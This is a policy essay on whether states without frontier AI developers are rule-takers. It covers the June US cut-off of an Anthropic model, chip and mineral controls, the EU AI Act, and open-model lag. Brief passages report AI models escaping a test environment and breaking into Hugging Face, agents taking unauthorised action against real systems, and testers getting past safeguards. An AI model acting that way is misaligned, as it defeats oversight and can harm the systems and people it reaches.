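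Critics of the rule-taker argument can fairly point out that the order was also short-lived. But the public evidence suggests that it ended because of Anthropic's concessions. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a significant allocation of compute. According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Allied complaints may have helped, but there is no public evidence that they did.

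American users lost access too, and this probably did more to keep the episode short. An order that Anthropic could obey only by shutting out its American customers was unlikely to last. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about the implications for American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

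Foreign users should not rely on this protection, because it was partly an accident of drafting. Nationality is hard to check, but location is much easier, and Anthropic already declines to serve China. An order that named countries would have left most Americans online. The list of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to organisations in the United States while partners abroad waited. As identity checks improve, Washington will find it easier to cut off only foreigners.

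The companies' losses are a more lasting restraint. The loss of sales was probably small, since customers could fall back on other models, but the loss of trust may do more damage. Since June, foreign buyers have had a reason to keep a second supplier, or an open-weight model on their own machines, even if that model is somewhat worse. Farrell and Newman expected states to look for ways around a hub once someone had used it against them. Washington also gave up more than it needed to. Its stated concern was a flaw in one product, and it could have asked for a fix without showing all foreign customers that their access was conditional.

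The June order was not weaponised interdependence in the full sense either, because Washington demanded nothing from any foreign government. It was arguing with an American company about safeguards, and the rest of the world lost access as a side effect. The episode shows that the US government can cut off an ally within hours, but it is much weaker evidence of whether it would do so deliberately to win a dispute. SWIFT's disconnection of Iran is better evidence of that kind of pressure, but Iran was an adversary and Europe took part.

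### Chips, minerals and a clearer use of pressure

A rule that the Commerce Department put into force on 19 November 2026 may matter more to the countries it names. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Data centres also need a licence for chips that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The official reason is the risk that chips or computing time will reach China. The smuggling through Malaysia and ByteDance's rented clusters in Southeast Asia show that the risk is real.

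The rule exempts many buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, while a Malaysian company building one there needs a licence. The department may approve most applications, but the rule still gives American owners an advantage in the countries that have tried to do business with both sides.

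This rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter. Chips are physical goods that export law plainly covers, so the department can restrict what a data centre does with them without arguing that remote use is itself an export. The rule also seems to have had wider support inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

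China has less AI access to cut off than the United States does. It can restrict the online services of Chinese companies, and it could stop them publishing new models, but it can't recall open weights that people abroad have already downloaded. It has more leverage over minerals. On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that even foreign companies would need Chinese approval to export certain goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the measure covered chip and AI equipment made outside China. The measure closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with Washington, so it worked as a bargaining threat but did not become a lasting embargo.

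Beijing has been more direct with Japan. In February 2026, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 20 Japanese organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). This is closer to what Farrell and Newman describe than anything Washington did in June, because the target was foreign and the dispute was political. Japan has frontier-relevant industries of its own, so the ban shows that controlling one chokepoint does not protect a state from another state's use of a different one.

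### What states give in return for access

Cutting other states off has serious drawbacks for Washington and Beijing, and both gain more by offering access on conditions. The main American framework for this is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, among countries it trusts. Governments join by signing a declaration that commits them to cooperate but contains few enforceable obligations.

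The draft letter that Reuters reported in August would have treated membership as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives". Such a condition could easily backfire. India signed in February 2026 and also belongs to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia and has its own plans for AI governance. If Washington insisted on a choice, India might give up the smaller part of its ties with China, or decide that a declaration was not worth the trouble. The condition would work only if the benefits of membership were large and certain, and so far they are neither. Singapore was among the first signatories, but it was still on the November list of countries that need licences.

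The United Arab Emirates made a more concrete bargain, and some of its concessions came early. G42 disposed of its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments agreed on the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House announced that the UAE would also finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and would align its national security rules more closely with American ones to prevent chips from being diverted. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

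These terms are demanding, but the Emirates had a real part in setting them, so it is hard to call it a rule-taker on access. The deal did not make it independent, because American officials decide how many chips it may have, and its users, like everyone else's, lost Fable 5 in June. Few other states could make a similar deal, since they would need something comparable to offer, and Kenya, for example, can't offer to build a gigawatt of capacity in Texas.

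China's main institutional offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with developing countries, and suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. The proposal did not require members to give up American technology. China has good reason not to insist on this, because as the smaller supplier it gains from every country that is free to use both American and Chinese technology.

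An organisation of this kind could easily count as a "duplicative initiative". At present only Washington shows much interest in exclusivity. If the department enforced it, the United States would require its partners to buy only American, while China would let them buy from both countries. States that need the best models would probably accept the American condition. States that need only cheap, adequate models would lose less by joining the Chinese organisation, so Washington's threat to withhold access would be less effective against them.

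### Who draws up the list?

Companies wrote most of the terms of supply until the summer of 2026, although the argument usually treats Washington as the supplier. Anthropic chose which organisations would join Glasswing, in consultation with its existing partners and the US government. It looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most of them it estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The choice of organisations determined which countries were represented, and there is no sign that Anthropic asked foreign governments to nominate any.

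Even the European Union, which is used to regulating companies, had to wait for Anthropic to decide whether to let it see a security tool. Anthropic chose to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and then informed the European Commission over a weekend, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic's criterion was sensible, and its choice was probably more generous to foreigners than Washington's would have been, since the 26 June list included no foreign organisation.

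The US government then took over much of this role. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies would get the newest models, although the White House denied that it approved releases. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner could not tell whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, so allies may be subject to a rule they have not seen.

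Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how far a company can resist its own government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The designation was still in force in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

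Anthropic refused the US government's terms, and its business kept growing. So a developer can deny a government particular uses of its models, and could presumably do the same to a smaller state with much less risk. But it can't keep selling abroad if Washington forbids it. A foreign government's access therefore depends on the continued agreement of both the company and the US government.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's continued ability to influence its models was a security risk. Other governments could make the same argument, with more reason, about every closed American model they use. When the Pentagon disagrees with a developer, it can at least use American courts and export law and a large procurement budget. A defence ministry in Ottawa or Seoul that became dependent on Claude would have to worry about Washington as well as the company.

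## Do states without frontier developers still write rules that developers follow?

The US government's power over access doesn't determine who writes the laws that developers obey or who influences how they design their models. The European Union hosts no frontier developer, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine any developer that offers models there. Premise 5 is wrong about law if those companies change their products to comply with EU rules, and also partly wrong about design if they make the same changes for customers everywhere.

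### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for companies around the world without a treaty. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU law, and if running one version of its product is cheaper than running two, it follows that law everywhere. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* gives the usual example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Many multinationals applied GDPR-style standards across their whole business because that was simpler than managing different privacy rules in each country.

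Bradford argues that the effect depends on five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies won't give it up.
- The regulator has the expertise and the penalties to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually meets other countries' rules too.
- The target cannot move out of reach. A company can move its headquarters or its profits, but it can't move European consumers.
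- The product is too costly to make in separate versions for separate markets.

None of these conditions requires the regulator to have an industry of its own. Europe has regulated search engines and social networks for years without a large industry in either. The Brussels effect is therefore an obvious challenge to premise 5, provided the conditions hold for frontier AI.

### What the AI Act asks of model developers

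The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The original draft covered only applications of AI, but legislators added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built each model, disclose what they trained it on, and tell businesses that build on it what it can do.

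The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, including by trying to break their safeguards, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Act's threshold covers GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max but not Kimi K2 Thinking.

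A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, explains how to meet these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers dangers such as loss of human control and help with making biological or nuclear weapons. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must also decide under this chapter who oversees, owns and monitors risk and who provides assurance, and must give those people enough money, information and computing power.

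Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code on general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can show its compliance another way. Signing the code doesn't prove compliance. Schwab and colleagues point out that only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The code's detailed commitments therefore apply only to companies that chose to accept them.

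### Do the five conditions hold for frontier AI?

The size of the EU's market gives it leverage over frontier developers. It has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries, and few companies would want to lose them. But frontier developers are short of compute, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by leaving a market because it can sell the same capacity elsewhere. Developers may not keep this advantage, since a company with spending commitments for compute like Anthropic's will eventually need almost every customer it can find.

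**Regulatory capacity** is probably the weakest of the five. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, and the office plans to use outside scientists and testing firms, but it still relies heavily on what companies disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

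The office can demand documents, access models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 percent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or less than three weeks of its spending on compute. The maximum fine would be lower, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has grown so fast. The power to take a model off the European market is a much more serious threat.

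The EU has the most extensive binding rules for frontier models, but California now regulates them too. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that the EU code adds enough transparency beyond California's rules to justify the effort. If American developers would have done much of the same work to comply with California's rules, the EU deserves less credit for it.

A developer cannot escape the EU AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act covers any model offered in the EU. It can, however, delay a model or keep it out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Bertuzzi expects that some of the most advanced models may now arrive a few weeks late while developers finish their compliance work. Such a delay is a drawback of the law,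 but it also means the developer intends to comply. Withholding a model for a year would be better evidence that Europe depends on the developer more than the reverse.

Open-weight models are harder to control, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. The AI Office could fine a Chinese laboratory that published one, but a company with few European sales or assets has less to lose.

Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute about whether AI developers will offer one version in every market. One side argues that the GDPR forced companies to rebuild their data systems, so keeping a second, weaker system made no sense, whereas the AI Act mostly adds documents to a model that stays the same. On this view, a developer can give Europeans the full paperwork and everyone else the minimum at little cost. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU code of practice apply to the model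 itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

Each side is right about some of the code's duties. A company can write a risk assessment for European regulators without changing what it does elsewhere. But if it has trained a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, it is unlikely to train another version for Texas, although it could switch off a separate filter there. The code's rules on responsibility for risk are also hard to confine to Europe, because the company has only one board.

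### Which changes went worldwide?

The Act's clearest worldwide effect comes from Article 50, which requires AI-generated content to carry marks that software can detect. Anthropic now marks the output of models launched in the EU after 2 August "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Claude's text carries a hidden pattern, and media files carry a digital signature. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the marking covers the company's apps, its coding tool and its service for developers.

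Anthropic applies the mark worldwide but ties access to the text detector to European law. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the detector is for organisations that qualify under EU law, such as regulators, the media and independent researchers, and for some business customers with duties under the Act. This difference fits Bradford's theory well, since separate versions of the model's output would be awkward to maintain, while access to the detector is easy to restrict to approved users.

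Other developers have changed their practice too. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data, which anyone in the world can read, and Microsoft has changed its internal risk management, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Google and Meta said in July that they would adopt and develop marking tools. Meta's promise suggests that it intends to obey the law even though it refused to sign the code.

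The Act's effect on safety testing is much harder to judge. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before the code existed. The code may stop them from weakening these frameworks under competitive pressure, which would be valuable, but there is no good way yet to measure this effect.

The evidence about other companies is weaker than it sounds. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Of these, 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of the companies with one cited the Act. Of the companies citing it, 47 percent had their headquarters outside the EU, which is roughly 100 companies, or 3 percent of the sample. Many of them probably cite the Act because it applies to them, since it covers foreign companies whose AI systems Europeans use.

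Governments have been slower than companies to follow the EU. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had two laws modelled on the EU's AI Act but little capacity to supervise them, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. An expert on Canada has since told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law there.

### Enforcement and delay

The delays to the AI Act mostly affect its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in education and migration. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026), and postponed these rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported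 that developers have until 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce them (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

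The EU now has the legal power to insist on access to models, whereas in the spring European officials could only ask. OpenAI offered them access to a new model, but Anthropic withheld Mythos and declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as promising that the EU would get access after August "if needed".

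In late November the Commission was still gathering information about the incidents, a long way from imposing penalties. The procedure for fines was still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Under the draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a case could continue after the developer had replaced the model several times.

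Three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. Without that capacity, developers largely decide for themselves whether they have met Europe's rules.

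### How many other states bind developers?

The EU is unusual in trying to write rules for frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in 20 middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU itself. Between June and July 2026, five researchers searched the original texts for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning dangerous uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing. They collected 382 provisions from 101 documents, and experts on each jurisdiction checked the findings.

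| What the researchers found | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Provisions on at least three of the four subjects | 16 of 20 |
| Binding law of their own that reaches general-purpose AI | 10 of 20 |
| A public body that evaluates AI | 11 of 20 |
| Binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess risk | 2 (the EU and South Korea) |
| An evaluation body with power to act on its findings | 1 (the EU) |

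Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but a later section lists a South Korean provision as a requirement to do so. Either way, South Korea's penalties are much weaker than the EU's, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000).

These figures support premise 5 as a description of the present, since most middle powers have no binding rules for the companies whose models they use. But the study gives little reason to think that Washington, Beijing or the developers prevented them from writing any. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would put duties on developers, and none has passed. Chile's bill has stalled because of domestic politics. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's text at public hearings,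 and the administration that took office in March has not supported it. Smaller countries also have less reason to try, because a developer could leave their markets at little cost. For the same reason, the bills would be a harder test of premise 5 if they became law.

The mapping covers what documents require, not what happens in practice. Its framework draws partly on the EU Act, which helps the EU score well. It may also understate the force of informal rules. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires companies that supply generative AI to its government to pass tests, and to pass them again after a major model update. This lets it use its purchasing power without passing a law for all developers.

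Most states have more influence over how people use AI than over how companies build it. The prohibitions in the study address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Brazil's electoral court regulates synthetic campaign material, and financial supervisors in several countries have told banks how to manage AI risks. These rules apply to organisations the state already supervises, so they don't depend on a developer in California cooperating or on the state being able to change the model.

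### The case against regulating from outside

In January 2026 Leicht argued that middle powers should mostly give up trying to shape frontier development. Leicht accepts that the code's safety chapter is an effective way to implement the Act, but argues that Europe won't be able to enforce it once it becomes a burden, because a developer can ask the US government for help and European governments have to fear retaliation. Leicht also argues that foreign rules work best when officials negotiate them quietly, and that AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht would have these countries use their limited influence to protect themselves against misuse and to put AI to good use.

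The fear of retaliation is reasonable. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's digital market rules. But so far the AI Office has only asked for information, which takes a developer little effort. Leicht's prediction won't be properly tested until the office orders a company to delay, change or withdraw an important model. Leicht also grants in *The Awareness Gap* that if rules in much of the world slowed AI adoption, investors might put less money into AI. A small country couldn't have this effect alone, and a large group would have to accept slower adoption at home to achieve it.

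Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The term fits the AI Act, which doesn't make Europe independent. The Act could not have kept Fable 5 running in June, and it can't oblige a developer to serve Europe. But a state that sets conditions on what companies sell there has some part in setting the terms of its dependence, so it isn't a rule-taker where law is concerned.

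Dependence on American models could still weaken the law over time. The Commission can credibly threaten to order a model off the market while customers can switch to another. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on a single American model, withdrawing it would harm them, and the developer would know that. Building the capability that Brookings wants Europe to have would therefore also make European regulation more effective.

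### Testing by invitation

Britain is an exception to Vashistha's complaint that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and tested, though the complaint is fair for most countries. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, tries to defeat their safeguards, and studies how much they help people cause harm. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute reported in July 2026 that it had found 19 cases from ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

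Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. Developers choose which models to submit, and it can't make them fix what it finds or delay a release. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2025 that they had strengthened their safeguards after British testers found ways around them. Britain has therefore directly influenced the design of frontier models without having a frontier developer of its own, though this influence lasts only as long as the companies want the help. They have good reason to want it, since skilled testers are scarce and weaknesses are easier to fix before release.

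Few other governments could copy this quickly. The institute has influence because its staff are good enough to find problems the developers missed. A new institute with a small budget might offer the companies nothing they need.

Britain now wants to use some of this standing to establish international rules. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill.

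The drawback of that order is that an agreement could take years, and until Parliament passes a law the institute will depend on the developers' consent. The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because it includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either of them could block or dilute the text. Leicht sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate what it does on AI, and thinks that even a Democratic administration would have little enthusiasm for European regulation of American companies. The EU is more hopeful. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, it has renewed its push for a global pact since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI.

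The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, is a modest precedent. It opened for signature in 2024, and Schwab and colleagues found nothing in it aimed specifically at general-purpose models. None of the 11 non-member countries that negotiated it was African. The "independent checks" in the Manchester Compact would give other states more say over testing if they required developers to admit outside testers. If each government could decide what counts as independent, the United States and China could sign the compact without changing much.

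## How much does it matter to be behind the frontier?

A state that cannot train a frontier model can still use a weaker one. Premise 5 assumes that such a state is still dependent, which is true only if there is a large gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives (the "frontier premium").

The premium limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose a country gets a net benefit of *F* a year from the best foreign model, after paying for it, and would get *A* from the best alternative that nobody can withdraw. Let *S* be the cost of switching, spread over the same period. The most the country should concede to keep its access is

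*F* − *A* + *S*.

If a tax office can sort its letters just as well with a free model, *F* − *A* is zero or less, and a country threatened with losing the frontier model would concede only enough to avoid the trouble of switching. With the same number of frontier developers, the country might concede a great deal if only the best model can find the flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker does.

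### How far behind are the alternatives?

For states behind the frontier, the main alternative is an open-weight model. Späth calls the usual pattern a "rubber-band dynamic", in which the leaders pull away and open models catch up within months. The record since 2023 mostly supports this. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* scores models on the tests in use when they came out, with the best result set at 100. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 40, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94, against 96 for GPT-4o.

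Another way to measure the gap is by how much earlier a closed model reached the same score as an open one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that this lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 and had shrunk to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports a lag of 93 days as of 3 December. The best open model was then Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so estimates depend partly on their date. They also cover only models on public sale, and developers may have had stronger ones in private.

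Open models are further behind at attacking and defending computer systems. In the July tests by CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open model. But it completed the simulated attack on a company network only once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski call the remaining gap "real but narrowing".

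The gap between open-weight models and the frontier on cyber narrowed between 2025 and the summer of 2026, but the narrowing may have stopped since. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June, nearly five months before K3.1 Pro's weights.

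How much a lag in months reduces a model's usefulness depends on how fast models are improving, so a ten-month lag when progress is slow may matter less than a three-month lag when it is fast. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models are *L* months behind, the best models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3. This helps explain how Chinese models could be 18 points behind on the Intelligence Index in December with a lag of only a few months.

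The premium also varies with the work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observes that most corporate work, such as routine coding, summaries and customer service, doesn't need the smartest model. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The premium can even be negative once price is counted. AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, on security tasks that both could do reliably. At the developers' advertised prices, it calculated a cost of $12.50 a task for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek.

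There is some evidence against this optimism. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. No model was reliably good enough, and 11 tasks from one research group are a small sample. Still, real office work is messier than most tests, so test scores may understate the advantage of frontier models.

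### Four possible worlds

Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, combine the premium with a second variable, the speed of frontier progress. Nobody knows how fast that will be. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories think superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years if larger models keep improving at the present rate. Other researchers are more sceptical. The two variables give four worlds:

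| World | Progress | Premium | Who gains most | Are other states rule-takers on access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The leading developers and the US government | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Suppliers and their favoured allies | Those in the lower tiers |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | States and companies that reorganise quickly | Mostly no |
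| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Good users of AI in any country | No |

Chokepoint World would arise if large amounts of compute kept producing dramatic gains, developers learned to block distillation and protect their methods, and export controls preserved the American lead in chips. One or a few companies would then have systems that others could not easily copy. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that Washington would have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict access to them, and see this beginning with the June 2026 cut-off. A few states could protect themselves by controlling something that American developers need, but most could not, so the conclusion that other states are rule-takers would largely hold.

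But in this world Chinese systems also fall rapidly behind American ones, so China might become a rule-taker on access too, or at least a supplier of second-rate models. The case that other states will be rule-takers is therefore strongest when there is only one leading player, which undermines the description of AI as a two-player contest.

The main uncertainty is whether developers can prevent copying. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* (February 2025), Leicht warned against relying on open models. He argued that following the leaders is easier early in a new approach to AI, and that governments' security concerns would make open release of the best models less likely. Nearly two years later, the general lag is shorter and Moonshot still publishes its best weights. Leicht could still be right, because Washington only began a serious campaign against distillation this autumn.

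**Tiered Access** requires something that keeps followers behind, because they catch up more easily when the frontier hardly advances. Chinese developers might stop publishing their weights, or the best models might become so expensive to run that only the hyperscalers could offer them. Suppliers could then give close allies the best models and other customers an older or restricted version. AI Frontiers describes a military view of the race, in which a great power would tightly control third countries' access to its best systems.

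States in the lower tiers would be rule-takers, while those in the upper tiers might have helped to set the terms, as G7 governments hoped to do with their "trusted partner" scheme. Slow progress would also give all states years to bargain or find substitutes.

Transform or Die would result if progress stayed fast and open developers kept up, perhaps because distillation still worked or new methods leaked quickly. Any country with enough chips would soon have very capable AI, and so would its competitors and enemies. Leicht and Ball point out that middle powers have functioning economies and bureaucracies, and therefore "something to transform", which the least developed countries largely lack. A government that was slow to adapt could do very badly under pressure from faster rivals, but no supplier could make it obey by threatening to withdraw a model.

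The conclusion that other states become rule-takers is weakest in the Adopt for Advantage scenario, where scaling stops yielding worthwhile gains and good models become a commodity. Prices would fall towards the cost of running the models. Users would benefit, but developers that have committed to huge compute purchases could be in serious financial trouble. States would still have to buy chips from a few suppliers, but slow progress would let them keep using old chips for longer.

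Progress is clearly fast at the end of 2026, so the two slow worlds are possible futures, not the present. Routine office work already looks like Transform or Die, because cheap models can do much of it. Security research and long independent projects are closer to Chokepoint World. A state can be in both worlds at once, and a single national figure for the premium would hide this.

### When a few months are decisive

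Being a few months behind may matter a great deal when the user has an opponent. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts "a security deficit it cannot afford". Attackers could use stolen models, bypass the safeguards on closed models, or download open models that are nearly as good.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a short lead can do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and about five months later reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was similarly good at exploiting software flaws. In between, the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restricted release worked, but the head start was clearly useful.

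Countries outside the programme got some of the benefit, because a repair to a common browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. They got less help with software that only they use, such as a national tax system. To protect that software, a government's own engineers need a strong model before attackers have one.

How much the deficit matters also depends on the adversary. An intelligence service with a closed frontier model has an advantage over a bank that uses open models, but a criminal gang that relies on the same open models as the bank does not. For many American allies, though, the most worrying foreign power is China, whose best known models are mostly open. Unless China has much better models that it hasn't released, these allies could match its models by downloading them, although matching the skill of its hackers would be harder.

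The economic version of the argument is less convincing. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht predicts that countries with their own frontier AI will keep extending their lead once economies rely on it. That requires the lag to grow. If followers get the same technology four months late and can use it equally well, they reach the same level of income four months late. With growth of 3 percent a year, they would always be about 1 percent poorer than the leader. Even with growth of 30 percent, the gap would stay at about 8 percent.

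A constant lag can still ruin individual companies. If two drug companies are looking for the same molecule, the one with the better model may get the patent and leave the other with nothing. A country with many such industries should worry about even a small advantage at the frontier. The lag could also grow if AI systems that speed up AI research stayed inside the laboratories that built them.

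### Chinese models and American chips

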